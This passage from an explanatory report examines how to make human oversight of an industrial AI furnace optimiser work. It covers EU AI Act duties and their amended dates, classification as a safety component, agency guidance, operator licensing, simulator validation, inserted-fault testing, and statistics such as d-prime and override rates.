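- **Understand it.** Overseers must be able to grasp the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies. At the refinery, operators would need to know that the optimiser reads only thermometer A.
- **Stay aware of automation bias.** This clause matters most for systems that give people recommendations. Awareness is a modest aim, however. Many of Manzey and colleagues' participants accepted a wrong diagnosis despite a warning.
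- **Interpret its output.** An operator who sees "confidence: 93 per cent" has to know that the figure assumes thermometer A is correct.
- **Disregard it.** Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. An operator can reverse a set point, but not the damage if a tube has already burst.
- **Intervene or stop it.** A stop button or similar procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. Switching off the optimiser may not be enough if the ordinary controller then goes on holding the optimiser's last, excessive set point.

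These clauses mostly concern design. They would rule out a screen that shows only a new temperature, but they don't stop managers from ranking shifts by output.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An operator who needs a manager's consent to refuse a proposal would probably lack the necessary authority. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

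The Act does not define "support" or specify how much competence is enough. It does not require an examination or set a minimum staffing level, a response time or a limit on how many systems one person may oversee. A company with one remote operator for every hundred machines could claim to comply, and a regulator would have to argue that the company had not given the operator enough support.

### New dates, and a separate path for machinery

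The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which now apply from two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including safety components of critical infrastructure.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and pressure equipment.

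One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

The standard on human oversight is still a draft. The contents page of its German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists sections on reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Article 14 covers none of these in detail, so the final standard could matter as much to engineers as the article.

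The amendments also changed a separate duty on AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. People who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent.

The Act covers a system that enters service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, unless the system is meant for use by a public authority. A company that installs an optimiser in 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to meet Article 14. Companies and regulators may well disagree about whether retraining the model, or lowering the weight it gives to tube wear, is a significant design change.

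Articles 14 and 26 will not apply directly to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, and its rules on quality management, providers' logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

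The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26. The maker of a driverless haul truck would have to design it for human oversight, but the mine that bought it might have no duty to assign competent overseers. General workplace safety law partly fills this gap by requiring employers to train people who use work equipment.

### Whether the furnace optimiser is covered

Whether the Act covers the furnace optimiser depends largely on whether it is a "safety component". Under the amended definition, software has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation does not count, unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The optimiser could therefore be a safety component even if its vendor calls it an efficiency tool.

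An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because of where it is used. The Act's critical infrastructure category includes road traffic and utilities but not oil refining, so the refinery's system is not high-risk on this basis, even if an airport depends on the refinery's fuel.

A district heating plant with the same optimiser would be in a listed sector, but the optimiser might still not be classed as high-risk. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification, summarised in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), exclude tools that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost. They also cover only companies that a government has designated as "critical entities", so the same software could be high-risk at one plant and not at another.

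Some of the draft examples are questionable. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* describes an AI system that warns a grid control centre of impending outages. The Commission's draft treats it as outside the high-risk category, partly because a false warning would not create an outage. But a missed warning could do harm. Staff at Buncefield and FirstEnergy took the silence of their alarms to mean all was well, and grid operators could come to rely on a good warning system in the same way.

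The other route is through product law. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets two conditions. The AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law on that product must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body normally checks the product. The draft's closest example to the furnace is software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Although its purpose is efficiency, the software is a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire, and the danger is more than theoretical.

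Suppose thermometer A drifts low and the optimiser keeps calling for more heat. If the safety instrumented system trips only when the oil flow is low, it will not stop the tubes from overheating at normal flow. A malfunction could then contribute to a burst tube, which makes the optimiser a safety component. If a separate device also cut the fuel whenever the tube walls became too hot, the vendor could argue that a malfunction would lead only to lost production.

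The furnace must also meet the second condition. Pressure equipment often needs a third-party assessment, but EU pressure equipment law generally does not cover the assembly of an industrial installation by its user on site. The Act might therefore not cover a refinery that buys an optimiser separately and connects it to an old furnace, even if a bad set point could kill someone.

| Software | Probable position under EU law |
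|---|---|
| Plans which crude oil to buy | Not high-risk, because a failure would cost only money |
| Optimises the furnace, with separate protection against every dangerous set point | Probably not a safety component |
| Optimises the furnace, where a bad set point could burst a tube | A safety component, but high-risk only if the furnace is a product that needs third-party assessment |
| Predicts runaway pressure and shuts the equipment down | A safety component by purpose, with the same condition about the product |
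| Steers a driverless haul truck | Subject to the requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation |

These answers are provisional because the guidelines are a May 2026 draft that predates the final amendments. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. An owner who doesn't want to depend on the classification can use the purchase contract to require the abilities in Article 14, and can adopt the staffing duty in Article 26 as company policy.

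### What the nine agencies advise

The guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC issued with seven other agencies in December 2025 applies to the refinery optimiser whether or not the optimiser counts as a safety component, but the guidance is voluntary.

The agencies cite safety and delays in the software as reasons to limit AI's active control without a human in the loop. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest adding points where a person must step in. A safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the plant's state could trigger the intervention.

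They also advise owners to set thresholds for returning to systems without AI. At the furnace, the ordinary controller could take over from the optimiser whenever thermometers A and B differ by more than three degrees for a minute, and hold a cautious 355 °C until an engineer had found the fault. The operator would no longer have to notice the difference at four in the morning. The log records the AI's actions under a separate identity, so the engineer could also see which recent set points came from the optimiser and which from the operator.

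The agencies recommend that owners ask vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Contracts should specify when AI features can be switched off and give the operator control over this. The agencies also want staff to learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a vibration reading or their own senses.

The guidance leaves the owner to choose the thresholds and does not explain how to show that a person would step in when needed. The agencies also warn that current AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants.

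### Licences that test the overseer

Neither the AI Act nor the agencies' guidance requires an overseer to pass a test. In the United States, a person who operates a reactor's controls needs an individual licence from the NRC for that particular plant. Applicants must meet medical standards and pass a written examination and an operating test, and they take requalification tests for as long as they keep the job. Airline captains must qualify for their type of aircraft and pass regular proficiency checks, normally in a simulator.

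Licensing makes competence easier to enforce. A company that puts an unlicensed person at a reactor's controls breaks the law even if nothing goes wrong. Under Article 26, a regulator may have to show that an operator's training was inadequate, and might not try until after an accident.

A licence shows that someone could handle the examiner's scenarios, which may not include the emergency that eventually happens. The two pilots at the controls of Air France 447 were licensed, but neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Examinations also work better when equipment changes slowly. If a vendor updates an optimiser every few months, an operator who passed last year's test may have learned the weaknesses of an old version.

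A refinery could create its own authorisation at much lower cost than a state licence. Operators would oversee the optimiser only after refusing bad proposals and accepting good ones on a simulator. They would repeat the test after any major update.

### Green's objection, and the replies

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. He also found that the policies legitimise flawed or controversial algorithms, because officials can answer any criticism by pointing to the human who checks the output. Blame then shifts towards that human and away from the people who chose the algorithm.

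His alternative places the burden on the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. To rely on human oversight as a safeguard, it would need adequate evidence that people could provide that oversight. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and decide whether to approve the system.

Green writes about government decisions in areas such as criminal justice and welfare. A judge who wrongly follows a risk score may never learn of the mistake, whereas a furnace operator usually finds out whether the temperature was right. Plants also have separate safety systems, and engineers can rehearse a burst tube on a simulator. People may therefore oversee plant software better than judges oversee risk scores.

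Green's argument about legitimacy applies to industry with little change. The second refinery could truthfully tell an inspector that a trained operator approves every proposal, but this would reveal almost nothing about safety. HSE guards against this in risk calculations by limiting how much credit a company can claim for an operator's response. The nuclear rules on credited manual actions come even closer to Green's proposal, because the owner must show that people can do the task before relying on them.

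Other scholars accept much of his evidence but think institutions can make oversight work. Johann Laux's "Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence" (2023) assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies make similar assumptions about officials, and respond with limited powers, fixed terms and outside review instead of abolishing the offices. Laux proposes similar principles for overseers, including a duty to give reasons, periodic mandates, collective decisions and transparency. At the furnace, a second person could review large temperature increases, with operators taking turns as reviewer.

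Gaube and colleagues' checklist fits this approach. But neither it nor Laux's principles come with measurements of how many errors the resulting overseers catch.

The two sides differ mainly about what to do while that evidence is missing. Green would not let an institution rely on the overseer until it had the evidence, while the institutional designers would improve the arrangement while it is in use. Green's rule is reasonable for a furnace that already runs safely under an ordinary controller, because waiting only wastes some fuel and reduces output. The rule is harder to defend for driverless cars if they injure fewer people than human drivers do, because more people would be injured during the wait. In either case, an owner who can test the overseers has less need to settle the dispute in theory.

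### Validating a whole control room

The most thorough established test comes from the nuclear industry. *NUREG-0711* (2012), the NRC's guide for reviewing how reactor designers account for human factors, calls it integrated system validation. The test of a credited manual action covers a single task, while this one covers the equipment, software, procedures and crew together. It works roughly as follows:

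1. The designers build a simulator that closely reproduces the control room's displays and controls, and the plant's behaviour over time.
2. They recruit crews who represent the people who will work there. Members of the design team can't take part, because they know too much about how the system is supposed to work.
3. They choose scenarios that cover normal operation, equipment failures and accidents. Some scenarios include failures of the displays and automation.
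4. They decide before the test what counts as a pass. They measure whether the plant stayed within its limits and whether the crew performed the necessary tasks, along with situation awareness and workload.
5. They investigate any problems, correct the important ones and test again if needed.

A refinery could run a smaller version of the test before letting operators rely on a new optimiser. A test whose only scenario was a pump failure with the optimiser working normally would have the weakness that Wickens and colleagues found in the nuclear study of automation. The optimiser must be wrong in at least one scenario. In another, it should make an unusual but correct proposal, so that a crew can't pass by refusing everything. The testers could also have a production manager telephone to ask why output has fallen, since an operator's authority may be different in practice once someone challenges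 it.

The time limit should be based on how long the plant gives the operator to act. In the earlier example of the failing pump, the operator had to cut the fuel by the seventh minute, so a crew that found the fault in nine minutes would fail however good its diagnosis. An average across crews could hide this failure. If three crews took four, five and nine minutes, their average of six would be within the limit, even though the third crew had lost the furnace.

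One weakness of simulator tests is that crews know they are being tested. The tests are also expensive, so few crews take part and each sees only a few scenarios.

### Inserted faults, hits and false alarms

Inserting unannounced faults into ordinary shifts shows more about everyday attention. Airports already use this method through threat image projection, software that adds pictures of weapons or explosives to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. The screener then learns that the picture was a test. Test faults at the furnace would work the same way.

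Inserted pictures test only one part of a checkpoint. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests also covered body searches and how officers responded to alarms. A refinery likewise needs some full drills, in which someone has to telephone a colleague, walk to the pump or reach the duty engineer at night.

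Testers should count two kinds of response. The hit rate is the share of bad proposals that the operator refuses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good proposals that the operator also refuses. Suppose two operators each see 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are bad:

| | Refuses bad proposals | Refuses good proposals | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | 90% | 40% | 1 | 396 |
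| Second operator | 80% | 2% | 2 | about 20 |

The first operator catches more bad proposals, but mostly by refusing a great deal. Psychologists separate the ability to tell good from bad from the general readiness to refuse with a measure called d-prime:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. The first operator's d′ is 1.28 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.5, and the second's is 0.84 − (−2.05) ≈ 2.9, so the second operator is much better at telling the proposals apart. If burst tubes are the main concern, the company could ask the second operator to refuse more readily. That operator would probably then get more hits and make fewer needless refusals than the first. The first operator needs better information or training.

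### Why override rates mislead

The override rate, which is the share of proposals that operators refuse or change, is easy to read from a log. It is also a poor measure of oversight by itself, because it depends on both the operator and the optimiser. Suppose two plants each receive 1,000 proposals:

| | North plant | South plant |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals | 20 | 100 |
| Bad proposals refused | 18 | 10 |
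| Good proposals refused | 2 | 10 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Bad proposals approved | 2 | 90 |

Both plants report an override rate of 2 per cent, but operators at the south plant approve 45 times as many bad proposals. A change in the rate over time is just as ambiguous, because a fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent could mean that the optimiser has improved or that the operators have stopped checking.

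A target for overrides would make matters worse, since operators could meet it by refusing harmless proposals. The company can learn more by having engineers judge how many proposals in a random sample of approved ones were bad, without telling them what the operator decided. Together with the results of inserted faults, their judgments help show whether the override rate is low because the optimiser is good or because the operator is inattentive.

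Tests of oversight also need to measure how managers respond to operators' reports and refusals. A company can record how long it takes to fix a fault after operators report it, and whether operators who refuse more proposals receive worse appraisals or fewer promotions. An operator may pass every simulator test and still approve a doubtful proposal during a normal shift if the last three reports led to no action.

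### What 30 drills without a miss show

Suppose that operators face 30 unannounced faults and catch all of them. It would be tempting to conclude that they almost never miss. If the true miss rate is p, and each drill is independent of the others, the probability of 30 successes in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰.

If operators missed 1 fault in 10, they would catch all 30 only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so the miss rate is probably below 10 per cent. If they missed 1 in 20, they would catch all 30 about one time in five (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21), so the drills can't rule out that miss rate.

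The usual 95 per cent limit is the miss rate at which a set of drills with no misses would occur only 5 per cent of the time. For 30 drills, that is about 9.5 per cent. Dividing three by the number of drills approximates this limit and gives 10 per cent here. One miss in the 30 would raise the limit to about 15 per cent.

The result reasonably supports a risk calculation that assumes operators fail 1 time in 10. It is far from enough to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100, which would take 299 drills without a miss. At one drill a week, that would take almost six years, and the staff and software would probably change in that time. This is a practical reason for regulators to limit the credit that companies can claim for human operators.

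The calculation also assumes that the drills resemble real faults. If all 30 involved a drifting thermometer, they would show little about whether operators would notice a failing pump. A pooled result can also hide one weak operator. If ten operators took three drills each, someone who normally missed half of all faults would still have a 1 in 8 chance of catching all three.
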